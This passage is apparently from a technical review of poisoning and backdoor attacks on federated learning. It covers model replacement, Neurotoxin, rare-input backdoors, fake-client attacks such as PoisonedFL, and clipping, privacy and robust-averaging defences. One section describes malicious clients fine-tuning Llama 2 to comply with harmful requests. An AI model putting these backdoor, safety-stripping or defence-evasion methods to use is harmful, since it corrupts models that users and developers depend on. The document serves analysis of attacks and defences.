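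After one malicious update, the backdoors worked almost every time, and accuracy on the main task did not drop. Poisoning the training data without scaling the update failed to plant a backdoor in one round. A single scaled update could also plant ten word-prediction backdoors at once, each at least 90% accurate, while reducing main-task accuracy by less than 1%.

An attacker with more clients gets more chances to be selected. The table shows the share of clients needed for similar average backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds.

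| Task | Scaled updates | Poisoned data alone |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1% | 20% |
| Next word, 50% backdoor accuracy | 0.01% | 2.5% |

The word task has 80,000 clients, so 0.01% is 8 clients and 2.5% is about 2,000. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also give 400 as the number needed with data poisoning, so scaling reduced the number of clients needed by a factor of between 50 and 250. With 8 malicious clients, the server selects one about once in 100 rounds, so the 50% average came from roughly one malicious update per run.

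The image results come from a narrow test. Only the attacker had training images with the backdoor feature, and the 1,000 test images for each backdoor were made by rotating and cropping three photographs. In both tasks, the server accepted updates of any magnitude.

How long a backdoor lasted depended on the phrase. One that completed "like driving" with "Jeep" was among the weakest, but still worked for more than 20 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that backdoors using common phrases fade faster because honest clients' data also contain those phrases. The embedding table holds 94% of the word model's parameters, and each client changes only the rows for words in its own data. A backdoor that relies on rare words can therefore go many rounds without being overwritten.

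In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted very early disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. Early updates from honest participants are large and similar to one another, so they overwrite more of the attacker's change.

### What clipping does to the attack

The scaled update is very long, so clipping weakens it severely. In a cohort of 1,000 with η = 1, replacing the global model with one at distance 5 takes an update of length 5,000. If the server clips that update to length 1, the model moves by only 0.001. The attacker would need about 5,000 such contributions, all in the same direction, even if honest clients did nothing to reverse them. With one malicious client per round, that would take about 5,000 rounds, longer than any of the Gboard training runs described earlier.

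Honest clients usually reverse some of the change. Suppose their training removes 1% of the planted shift in each round. The shift stops growing once they remove as much per round as the attacker adds. One malicious client per round could then sustain a shift of only 0.1, and a shift of 5 would take 50 malicious clients per round, or 5% of the cohort. If honest training removed only 0.1% per round, five malicious clients per round would be enough. An attacker therefore benefits greatly from a backdoor that honest training removes slowly.

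The distance to a backdoored model can also be much less than 5. For the sentence about pasta from Astoria, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' update had a length of 53.3 after scaling by 80, so X was about 0.67 away from G. With 1,000 clients per round and a clipping limit of 15, covering that distance in one round would take about 44 malicious clients. This roughly matches their experiment with the same number of clients per round, in which the attack remained effective if at least 50 were malicious. Clipping and noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

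Sun, Kairouz and colleagues were more optimistic about clipping in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They trained a classifier on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. One client in each round was malicious and knew the clipping limit. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s, and honest clients could have the same digits with correct labels.

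Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped this attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit of 3 rarely affected them. Adding a little noise to the model also weakened the attack when the limit was 5. Without clipping, the attack was less successful when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

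Naseri and colleagues repeated these tests and found that clipping worked less well on text. On handwritten digits, a clipping limit of 5 combined with a little noise reduced backdoor accuracy from about 88% to 16%. On Reddit comments, three backdoors were still 60% to 70% accurate with a limit of 10. The limits are not directly comparable because the models differ, and a lower limit might have reduced accuracy further on Reddit.

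All these results assume that the server can enforce the limit, which is harder with secure aggregation.

### Inputs that honest clients rarely have

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, honest clients could correct the backdoor because they had the same digits with the right labels. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) instead chose inputs that honest clients almost never have. They taught an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and a digit classifier to read 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. For a next-word model, they chose sentences about Athens that ended in a negative word.

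These backdoors worked when only 0.5% to 1% of all clients were malicious, in simulations that mostly used 10 or 30 clients per round. The attacker didn't have to craft its updates, because ordinary training on a mixture of normal and mislabelled examples gradually planted a backdoor despite clipping. The attack was weaker, but still fairly effective, when honest clients held half of the unusual examples with correct labels.

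A small trial by Bagdasaryan and colleagues also suggests that rare phrases make backdoors easier to plant. When they replaced "is" with the much rarer "tastes" in the Astoria sentence, the length of the scaled update fell from 53.3 to 26.7. An attacker could deliver the shorter update in half as many clipped contributions.

Wang and colleagues also proved a link between backdoors and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. If altering each of N inputs by at most ε gives the attacker's chosen answers, then under certain conditions changing one layer of the network will do the same for the unaltered inputs. The size of that change is at most

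ε · √N / ρ

where ρ is larger when the layer represents different examples more distinctly. If tiny alterations can fool the model, a backdoor may therefore be close to the current model, and clipping would be a weaker obstacle. However, the proof needs a layer at least as wide as the total number of ordinary and backdoor examples. Networks trained on large datasets don't satisfy that condition, so the formula gives no firm limit for a keyboard model.

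A rare input also limits the damage, because few users will ever trigger the backdoor. Those who do may belong to a small group, such as people with unusual handwriting. Defences can also make the model less accurate for the same people. When Wang and colleagues added enough noise to suppress the backdoor, accuracy fell more for correctly labelled Southwest planes than for images in general.

### Parameters that honest clients rarely change

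In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) tried to make backdoors last longer even for common inputs. Their method relies on most of the change in each round occurring in a small fraction of the parameters.

1. The attacker looks at how the global model changed in the previous round and identifies the parameters that changed most.
2. It trains its copy of the model on the backdoor while leaving those parameters alone, typically the top few percent.
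3. It returns the resulting update, which honest clients are less likely to overwrite.

The first step requires two consecutive global models, so the attacker needs a pool of phones to collect them if each phone has to wait between rounds. The change from an earlier round, or the combined change over several rounds, might also work if the same parameters keep changing the most.

Zhang and colleagues measured how many rounds a backdoor's accuracy stayed above 50% after the attacker left. Their main test used 8,000 Reddit users, with 10 clients per round. In each round of the attack, one of the 10 was malicious. The server clipped updates at the lowest limit that did not hurt training.

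| Phrase that triggers the backdoor | Rounds with a malicious client | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "People in [place] are" | 40 | 11 | 67 |
| "People in [place] are" | 80 | 44 | 197 |
| "[Skin colour] people are" | 40 | 17 | 70 |
| "[Skin colour] people are" | 80 | 78 | 123 |
| "Roads in [place] are" | 40 | 18 | 54 |
| "Roads in [place] are" | 80 | 124 | 235 |

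The phrases about roads include a rare-input backdoor like those of Wang and colleagues. With 80 rounds of attack, the backdoor for these phrases lasted longest under both methods. The exact numbers are probably noisy. When the attacker took part in 100 rounds instead of 80, the Neurotoxin lifespan for roads fell from 235 to 173, although a longer attack should, if anything, make the backdoor last longer.

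With 100 clients per round and 150 rounds of attack, the backdoor for the phrase about skin colour lasted 56 rounds with the ordinary method and 154 with Neurotoxin. An image backdoor lasted 116 rounds with the ordinary method and 279 with Neurotoxin, and one on handwritten digits lasted thousands. Adding a small amount of noise shortened a backdoor's lifespan from 17 to 13 rounds with the ordinary method and from 70 to 41 with Neurotoxin. Backdoors were easiest to plant in GPT-2, a language model with 120 million parameters, and lasted so long there that Neurotoxin made little difference.

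If a backdoor fails once half of the planted shift is gone, honest clients remove about 4% of the remaining shift per round when the lifespan is 17 rounds, and about 1% when it is 70. By the earlier calculation, the longer lifespan would reduce the number of malicious clients needed to sustain the backdoor by a factor of four.

Even so, 70 rounds is short compared with a training run. The Gboard model that trained for 3,000 rounds in five days would have completed 70 in less than three hours, so an attacker would still have to be active near the end to affect the finished model. The simulated attacker also supplied 10% of the updates in each round it joined, or 1% in the larger test, while one client in a cohort of 6,500 supplies about 0.015%. The lifespans therefore show how long a backdoor may last once it is in the model, but not how easily an attacker could plant one at that scale.

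### Backdoors under differential privacy

User-level differential privacy also limits how much one malicious client can raise the probability of a working backdoor. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, one client can multiply that probability by at most about 2.7. For ten malicious clients, the limit rises to a factor of about 22,000, which is too large to be useful, although clipping and noise may still make the attack difficult in practice.

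This protection depends on the server enforcing the clipping limit and adding the noise. In some other systems, each client adds noise during its own training to protect its data from the server as well. A malicious client can leave the noise out.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, measured how much this matters by training a classifier on handwritten digits with 120 clients, 30 of them in each round. The attacker wanted the model to give the same false label to every image with a small white square near one corner. The privacy guarantee covered single examples, not whole users. In the results below, the server used no further defence.

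| Malicious clients out of 30 | ε | Success if they add the noise | Success if they leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 41% | 89% |
| 4 | 5 | 82% | Almost 100% |
| 6 | 5 | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 77% | Almost 100% |

Noise from the malicious clients clearly weakened the attack, especially when there were few of them. When they added no noise, the honest clients' noise did little to stop the backdoor, even at ε = 1. Li and colleagues designed another attack that worked about as well as leaving out the malicious clients' noise.

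On tweets, the backdoor succeeded more than 93% of the time at every privacy level tested, whether or not the malicious clients added noise. But the model correctly classified only 56% to 65% of ordinary tweets as positive or negative, where guessing would get about half right, so it is hard to conclude much from this about a model that works well.

Even two malicious clients made up 6.7% of the cohort, far more than an attacker would need just to observe training. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on noise that clients add, but weaker evidence about large cohorts in which the server adds it. Noise from clients can also reduce accuracy. Naseri and colleagues found that, at ε = 3, it suppressed a digit backdoor better than clipping with a little noise did, but accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 62%, compared with about 90% with clipping alone.

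### The safety behaviour of language models

Companies that fine-tune a language model together could face a related attack. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tried to make a shared model comply with harmful requests while remaining useful for normal ones. This attack requires no secret phrase because it is meant to work on any harmful request.

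Ten clients fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 100 rounds. Three were malicious, and the server selected three clients per round. The malicious clients followed the normal training procedure but used examples in which the answer complied with a harmful request. They took these examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or generated them with another language model. The honest clients used chatbot conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat.

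The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that an automatic classifier judged safe. The last column shows this percentage after the server repaired the attacked model.

| Honest data | Malicious data | No attack | After the attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66% | 26% | 84% |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 66% | 11% | 83% |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43% | 12% | 82% |
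| WildChat | Generated | 43% | 6% | 73% |

Helpfulness scores changed much less, so a developer who tested only helpfulness might not notice the attack. Six alternatives to plain averaging raised the percentage of safe answers by at most about 5 points. The attack also worked with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, cutting safe answers from 55% to 9%.

The malicious clients did not need to enlarge their updates because each selected client supplied a third of the average. With random selection, about 71% of rounds would include at least one malicious client. Clipping would probably help little here, since the malicious updates come from ordinary training. A small share of malicious clients in a cohort of thousands would have much less influence.

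The experiment also started from a version of Llama 2 without safety training. The model had to learn refusals from the honest clients' conversations, and the attack largely prevented this. It may be harder to undo refusals that a model has learned thoroughly.

To repair the model, the server fine-tuned it for 500 steps on 1,000 examples of normal answers and refusals generated by another language model. When the damaged model generated the examples itself, 58% to 73% of its answers were safe afterwards. The developer can repair the model this way because they know what kind of behaviour to restore. Someone who doesn't know that a keyboard model has a backdoor about Astoria would have no reason to write training examples that correct it.

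## How much damage poisoning does at production scale

Most of the backdoor experiments gave the attacker at least 1% of the updates in the rounds it joined. Few attackers could control that large a share of a popular app's users. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), two of whose four authors worked at Google, tested how much a more realistic number of malicious clients can reduce a model's overall accuracy. Chen and colleagues later ran a similar test for backdoors.

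### How many phones an attacker could control

Earlier studies of attacks on accuracy usually assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. *XFED* (2026) still tests its attacks with 20% of clients malicious, in a cross-device setting with 10,000 clients.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that only two kinds of attacker are realistic. The first poisons data by choosing what goes into the app, for instance by typing nonsense, but the app's own code trains on that input and computes the update. This attacker never sees the model and prepares the bad data once, before training starts.

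The other attacker crafts updates, choosing the numbers their phones send. This requires changing the training code or the memory it uses, which a phone's operating system prevents ordinary users and apps from doing. The attacker therefore has to take control of the phone's software and hide this from attestation. They can then read the model whenever the server selects one of their phones, and adapt each update to it.

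Breaking into phones is hard, so Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that an attacker could craft updates on at most 0.01% of clients but could poison data on up to 0.1%. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from measurements of real attacks. They price a phone at about $25. The table uses that price for all of Gboard's installations and for two of the language populations listed earlier.

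| Devices that could train the model | 25% of them | 0.01% of them | Cost of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion (all installations) | 250 million | 100,000 | $2.5 million |
| 13 million (US English) | 3.25 million | 1,300 | $32,500 |
| 0.83 million (Portuguese in Portugal) | 207,500 | 83 | $2,075 |

The number of installations is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to attack one model. An attacker who wanted to disrupt the Portuguese keyboard would need to control a share of its users' phones, not of all phones with Gboard. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and pay skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app and its training tasks changed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such a team could make money more directly by stealing logins or committing advertising fraud.

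Their division also leaves out a mixed attack. They dismiss attackers who can see the model but only poison data, because anyone with that access could craft updates instead. This is true of a phone the attacker has broken into, but a few such phones could read the model while many unmodified phones supplied data designed to harm it. With an average of one compromised phone per cohort, the attacker would see 63% of the models.

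### Accuracy lost with plain averaging

To poison data, the researchers gave training examples the wrong labels. The simplest version reverses the list of labels, so in a task with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, class 2 becomes class 7. In another version, the attacker trains a substitute model and gives each example the label to which that model assigns the lowest probability. This version works less well if the attacker guesses the real model's structure wrong.

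The attack trained a copy of the global model to increase its error on ordinary data, then enlarged the resulting update as much as the server's rules allowed. Plain averaging sets no limit on an update's size, so the multiplier could be as large as 10²⁰.

The server selected 25 to 50 clients per round. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, CIFAR10 contains small photographs and Purchase contains shopping records.

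| Dataset | Clients | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% of clients poison data | 0.01% of clients craft updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning on phones is highly robust even without defences. This conclusion fits the data-poisoning results better than the others, because losing ten percentage points of accuracy to one client in 10,000 is a large loss. They call even a fall from 85% to 81% significant for a production system, since it affects most users and is hard to notice.

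The figures are also uncertain. The ten-point loss on FEMNIST appears in the paper's introduction, but the detailed results show losses of about 2 points from crafted updates and about 5 from poisoned data, from a starting accuracy of 82.3%. For Purchase, the detailed results describe the losses only as very low, which seems inconsistent with a loss of nine points. The CIFAR10 test had 1,000 clients, and 0.01% of that is a tenth of a client, so that share can't describe a fixed group of compromised devices.

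A bigger problem is that the paper measures damage by comparing the highest accuracy the model reached in any round with and without the attack. An update multiplied by 10²⁰ destroys the model at once, and according to the paper, a single selected attacker prevents any further learning. The accuracies in the last column may therefore mostly reflect how far training got before the server first selected a malicious client. The final model could be useless, although a developer who tested every version could keep the best one.

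The researchers attribute the robustness to random selection, since most rounds include no malicious client when these are rare. That depends heavily on the size of the cohort. With 0.01% of clients malicious:

| Clients per round | Rounds with at least one malicious client | Average wait for the first one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 200 rounds |
| 500 | 5% | 21 rounds |
| 5,000 | 39% | 2.5 rounds |
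| 6,500 | 48% | 2.1 rounds |

A model trained with Gboard's cohorts and plain averaging would have only two or three rounds to learn. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that larger cohorts make crafted updates more damaging under plain averaging, though they tested this with 1% of clients malicious. Large cohorts help differential privacy but would make an undefended system very fragile. However, an update large enough to do this damage is easy to reject or shrink.

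### Clipping compared with more elaborate rules

The main alternatives to clipping are robust averaging rules, which discard unusual updates or give them less weight. *Trimmed mean*, for example, removes the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest.

Suppose four honest clients want to change a parameter by +0.1, +0.2, −0.1 and 0, an average of +0.05. A malicious client sends +50. Plain averaging moves the parameter by 10.04. Clipping at 0.5 reduces this to 0.14, and trimming one value from each end reduces it to 0.10. If the attacker sends +0.2 instead, the value matches an honest client's, so neither rule can single it out. Clipping gives 0.08 and trimming still gives 0.10. Some attacks on robust rules work this way, shifting each parameter only slightly, within the normal variation between honest clients.

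Shejwalkar and colleagues compared several rules on CIFAR10 without any attack, to see what each one cost in accuracy.

| Rule | What the server does | How its work grows with n clients | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages all updates | n | 86.6% |
| Clipping | Shortens long updates, then averages | n | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops extreme values of each parameter, then averages | n log n | 86.6% |
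| Multi-Krum | Drops updates far from the others, then averages | n² | 86.2% |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | n log n | 84.2% |
| Krum | Keeps only the one update closest to its neighbours | n² | 46.9% |

Krum does badly because it discards almost everything the honest clients have learned. Data differ so much between phone users that an unusual update may come from an honest user whose data are unusual.

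With clipping, trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, attacks lowered accuracy by about 1 point or less at the shares of malicious clients that the researchers consider realistic. In most settings, this was still true when 1% of clients were malicious. At 10%, trimmed mean did worse than clipping on FEMNIST and about as well on CIFAR10. The attacker knew the clipping limit, so these results don't depend on keeping it secret.

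In one long test of 5,000 rounds, however, crafted updates from 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy by up to 5 points with clipping but not at all with the other two rules. The attacker controlled ten times the share of clients that the paper calls realistic, but the result suggests that small, clipped changes can add up over many rounds.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also say that the elaborate rules require too much computation to use when cohorts reach 5,000. This may be too pessimistic for small models. Multi-Krum would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates. For a model with 1.4 million parameters, that means roughly 17 trillion subtractions, which a modern graphics processor could probably do in seconds.

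Secure aggregation is a more serious obstacle, because robust rules need to compare individual updates and the server receives only their sum.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) notes that most robust rules also require fewer than half of the updates received in a round to be malicious. Random selection can break this condition in a small cohort. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) tested two robust rules with 20 clients, five of them malicious. Neither withstood an attack that pushed the model back towards its starting point whenever malicious clients formed a majority, but adding clipping solved the problem. If a server drew five of those 20 clients at random, about 7% of rounds would have a malicious majority. In a cohort of thousands with 1% malicious clients, this would practically never happen.

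Much of the evidence for elaborate defences comes from small groups of clients. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 defences against 15 attacks, but every client took part in every round. Most of the defences were also designed for data spread evenly across clients.

An even simpler defence against attackers who only poison data is to limit how much training data each client can use. The tests that produced the losses under plain averaging used 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples per malicious client, while an honest client had about 20 to 50. When malicious clients had at most 100 times the honest average, the damage was negligible for FEMNIST and CIFAR10. The app could enforce the limit, and an attacker who hasn't modified the app couldn't get around it.

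### What the platforms include

Of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues list, 11 have no explicit defence against poisoning. The other three (Flower, IBM's platform and Alibaba's FederatedScope) all offer Krum, the robust rule that reduced accuracy to 46.9% in the test on CIFAR10.

The platforms may be less exposed than this suggests. Twelve of the 14 support differential privacy, which normally includes some form of clipping. A developer who turned on user-level differential privacy with server-side clipping would therefore also limit malicious updates, though the survey doesn't count this as a defence against poisoning.

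### Backdoors with random selection

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks on overall accuracy, and they acknowledge that mislabelled data can plant a backdoor despite leading defences. Their results don't contradict the backdoor experiments, some of which already used small shares of malicious clients.

Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks on images, text and tables. They simulated 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were malicious, and the server chose 10 clients at random each round. The clients had different mixtures of data, trained for different lengths of time and sometimes failed to send their updates. The server used plain averaging without further defences.

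Three of the attacks were model replacement, Neurotoxin and the edge-case attack, which uses rare inputs. A fourth, the distributed backdoor attack, splits the trigger into parts and gives each malicious client one part to train on. The other two, CerP and A3FL, ran only on images. In CerP, malicious clients coordinate their poisoned data. A3FL keeps adapting the attack during training.

| Data | Which backdoors worked | Stability and cost to normal accuracy |
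|---|---|---|
| Texas100 (hospital records) | Edge cases worked consistently, while the distributed attack, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse | Some attacks fluctuated widely, but edge cases cost little accuracy |
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | The distributed attack worked well at one share of malicious clients, and model replacement hardly worked | Normal accuracy collapsed where the distributed attack worked |
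| CIFAR10 (photographs) | Several worked well | Success could fluctuate widely |
| IMDB and AGNews (film reviews and news) | Several worked well | The strongest attacks cost little accuracy |

On FEMNIST, attack success also fluctuated widely. Adding malicious clients didn't always help the attacker. But when data was evenly distributed and devices were reliable, several attacks worked almost perfectly on many of the datasets.

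The researchers averaged each backdoor's success rate over the last 10% of rounds (200 rounds for images and 50 for the other data) and measured how much it varied. A backdoor that works 95% of the time in the final round but averages 50% over this period would look far less dangerous than in studies that report only the last round. They measured normal accuracy the same way, since a backdoor that ruins the model is unlikely to stay hidden.

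These are sensible measures, but the test put model replacement at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues say that realistic attackers would not enlarge their updates, because a server without secure aggregation could notice and because enlargement harms normal accuracy. But model replacement depends on enlargement, which did not reduce main-task accuracy in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, and a server that can see a large update won't necessarily check for one. The paper also omits the scaling factors and other attack settings, so it is hard to tell how well each attack was tuned.

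Earlier results can be unreliable for similar reasons. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that the published code for A3FL allowed pixel values that no real image could have. Fixing this made the attack much weaker. The paper also reports that Neurotoxin's experiments trained and tested the backdoor on the same data, which may have made the attack look more successful.

Some newer attacks reportedly need very little access. *DOPA* (2025) describes an attack that uses a single malicious client, which takes part only occasionally. The attacker simulates how clients with different data would train, then looks for a trigger that works for all of them. The backdoor succeeded 70% to 100% of the time in most of the scenarios tested.

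### Five rounds in a row

To show how hard it is to attack repeatedly, Chen and colleagues calculate the chance that an attacker takes part in five consecutive rounds when the server selects 10% of clients each time. They get 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and call this almost impossible.

This is the chance for one particular device. An attacker with several devices needs only one of them in each round, and it can be a different one every time. If k of the 100 clients are malicious, the chance that the server picks at least one is

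p = 1 − C(100 − k, 10) / C(100, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. The chance for five particular rounds in a row is p⁵. Over 500 rounds, the attacker also has many opportunities for such a run to begin.

| Malicious clients | Chance in one round | Chance in five given rounds in a row | Chance of such a run within 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.001% | 0.4% |
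| 3 | 27% | 0.15% | 42% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.2% | 97% |
| 10 | 67% | 13% | Nearly 100% |

With 10 malicious clients, the most used in the paper's experiments, the chance that at least one is present in each of five given rounds is about 13,000 times the published figure. The same reasoning applies to phones that must wait between rounds, because malicious phones can take turns. If an attacker controlled 4,600 of a million devices and 1,000 were selected per round, at least one of the attacker's would be present in each of five given rounds about 95% of the time.

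Some attacks need several malicious clients in the same round, so having one present does not guarantee success. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 clients to get at least four of the ten places in 99% of rounds.

### The limits of small simulations

A simulation with 100 clients also makes attacks look less steady than they would be in a large system. If 10 of the clients are malicious and 10 clients are selected per round, a third of rounds have no malicious client and about a quarter have two or more, so the attacker's share of the updates ranges from zero to 20% or more. In a cohort of 6,500 from a population with the same proportion of malicious clients, the share would stay between about 9.3% and 10.7% in 95% of rounds. Some of the instability that Chen and colleagues measured may come from the small cohort.

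However, an attacker would struggle to control 10% of a large population. Even the lowest share they tested, 1%, is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for crafted updates. Dao and colleagues simulated much larger populations, including one of 660,120 people whose posts trained a model to recognise positive and negative sentiment. But their attacker controlled 10% of clients, or about 66,000 clients in that population, and the server selected only 50 clients per round.

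The two studies of realistic attacks also can't be used to check each other's conclusions. Chen and colleagues also implemented a range of attacks on overall accuracy, but left out the results because they were incomplete.

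## Poisoning with fake clients

The estimate that an attacker could craft updates on at most 0.01% of clients assumes that the attacker has to break into other people's phones. An attacker that simulates phones on its own computers could control a much larger share of clients, if the server accepts the fake ones. Fake clients have no real data, so the attacker knows only the global models the server sends them, but that can be enough to ruin the model's accuracy.

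### Pulling the model towards a bad one

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, describe the first poisoning attack designed for fake clients. The attacker picks a base model w′ that has the same structure as the global model but very low accuracy, for instance one with random parameters. In round t, every fake client that the server selects sends

update = λ · (w′ − wₜ)

where wₜ is the current global model and λ is a scaling factor, one million in most of the tests.

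Suppose the model is a single number, with wₜ = 2.0 and w′ = −3.0. The difference is −5, so each fake client sends −5,000,000. If the server clips updates to a length of 0.5, it reduces each one to −0.5. Clipping removes the effect of λ but keeps the direction, and the fake clients can push the same way again in the next round.

Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine clients and added between 10 and 250 fake ones. Their percentages are relative to the number of genuine clients, so they describe 100 fake clients as 10%, although that is 9.1% of the total. With plain averaging, 10 fake clients reduced the model to random guessing on all three datasets. Greatly enlarged random noise did the same, so this result is weak evidence about MPAF in particular.

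The trimmed mean, which discards extreme values of each parameter, was a harder test for the attack. The server was given the number of fake clients and trimmed accordingly. On the Purchase shopping records, 100 fake clients still reduced accuracy by 32%, and 250 reduced it by 49%. With 100 fake clients, neither random noise nor reversing the model's latest change reduced accuracy by more than 4%.

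Cao and Gong tested clipping together with the trimmed mean on pictures of clothing. Accuracy was 85% with no attack and no clipping. Under attack, it was 68% with the best clipping limit. Tighter limits narrowed the accuracy gap between the attacked and unattacked models but made the unattacked model much less accurate.

Mozaffari and colleagues found one reason clipping may not be enough. In their test on CIFAR-10 photographs, honest updates became shorter than the clipping limit as training converged, while the fake updates always reached it. After about 1,500 of 2,000 rounds, each fake client therefore had more influence than an honest one. A limit that shrinks as training converges would reduce this advantage.

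### Why changing directions cancel out

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, argue that earlier attacks lost much of their effect because their malicious updates cancelled out across rounds. They measured how often a malicious update pushed a parameter in the opposite direction from the round before. In a test on handwritten digits with the trimmed mean, MPAF always reversed more than 35% of its pushes. One likely reason is that MPAF pushes each parameter toward its fixed value in the base model, so once the parameter passes that value, the next push points back.

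An older attack called Fang chooses its updates to do the most damage in the current round. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, it reversed only about 10% of its pushes, and the model was very inaccurate. Later it reversed more than 40% of them, and the model recovered.

Suppose fake clients push one parameter by 1 unit in each of 100 rounds. If they always push upwards, their pushes total 100 units. If they choose up or down at random, the total averages zero, with a standard deviation of √100, or 10. The table also gives intermediate cases, assuming that each reversal is independent.

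| Chance that a push reverses the previous one | Typical total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 50% (random directions) | 10 |
| 35% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 0% (constant direction) | 100 |

The gap widens as training goes on. Over 6,000 rounds, the constant pushes add up to 6,000 and the random ones typically to about 77.

Xie and colleagues therefore designed PoisonedFL, an attack that pushes the model in the same direction throughout training. Before the attack starts, the attacker chooses at random whether to push each parameter up or down. The attacker doesn't need to know which direction is harmful, because moving a trained model far enough in a random direction ruins it. On the shopping records with clipping, PoisonedFL moved the model a total distance of 339, compared with at most 32 for seven other attacks.

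### What the attacker learns from successive models

The direction is fixed in advance, but the attacker has to choose the size of each push so that the server doesn't discard it. PoisonedFL bases this choice on the global models:

1. The attacker subtracts the two latest global models to find the last change.
2. It subtracts an estimate of its own contribution. What remains indicates how much honest clients change each parameter, and the attacker makes its pushes large or small in the same places.
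3. It sets the length of its update to a multiple of the length of the last change, starting at eight times.
4. It checks how many parameters have moved in its chosen directions over the last 50 rounds. If the number is no higher than chance would explain, the server has probably been discarding the fake updates, so the attacker reduces the multiple by 30%. It never goes below half the length of the last change.

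The check in the last step is very sensitive. In a model with 1.4 million parameters, about 700,000 would match the attacker's directions by chance, with a standard deviation of 592. The attacker needs only about 701,400 matches, or 50.1%, to conclude at the 1% significance level that its updates are getting through. It can therefore adapt to a defence without knowing what the defence is.

The attacker needs consecutive models for this, but with so many fake clients it almost never misses one. The main experiments had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and the server selected 10% of all clients per round, so each round included 24 fake clients on average.

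### Results against the main defences

The table shows the percentage of handwritten digits that the final model got wrong. Random guessing would get 90% wrong. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small set of trusted data. FLAME groups clients by the direction of their models and removes suspicious groups.

| Defence | No attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
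| None (plain average) | 2.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Clipping | 2.3% | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| Median | 4.7% | 8.7% | 86.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 2.8% | 75.3% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 3.4% | 88.7% |
| FLAME | 2.9% | 2.7% | 88.6% |

Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL against nine aggregation methods on five datasets. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the attack left the model's accuracy close to that of random guessing or worse. On CIFAR-10, fake clients numbering 5% of the genuine ones were enough to defeat every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

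Clipping failed here even though the limit in each round was the average length of the honest updates. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a cohort has 120 honest clients and 24 fake ones, all with updates of length 1. The fake updates are identical, so their sum has a length of 24. If the honest updates point in unrelated directions, as they largely do near convergence, their sum has a length of about √120, or 11, so the fake clients have more influence than the honest ones.

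The threat from PoisonedFL to a large system depends mainly on how many fake clients the attacker can enrol, because pushing in a constant direction doesn't compensate for having a tiny share of the clients. With clipping, fake clients that make up a sixth of every cohort can push the model by up to 500 times the clipping limit over 3,000 rounds. If their share is 0.01%, they can push it by at most 0.3 times the limit on average over the same number of rounds, even if honest training reverses none of it.

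### Defences designed for this attack

Xie and colleagues also tried to stop their own attack, PoisonedFL. One defence uses the fact that honest clients' updates change direction from round to round, while PoisonedFL's never do. It counts how many parameters change direction between a client's successive updates, divides the clients into two groups by that count and removes the group with fewer changes. It detected the original attack accurately on CIFAR-10. The attacker got around it by reversing the update's direction on about 8% of parameters, chosen at random each round, and making the changes to those parameters tiny. Detection then failed completely, and the attack still ruined the model.

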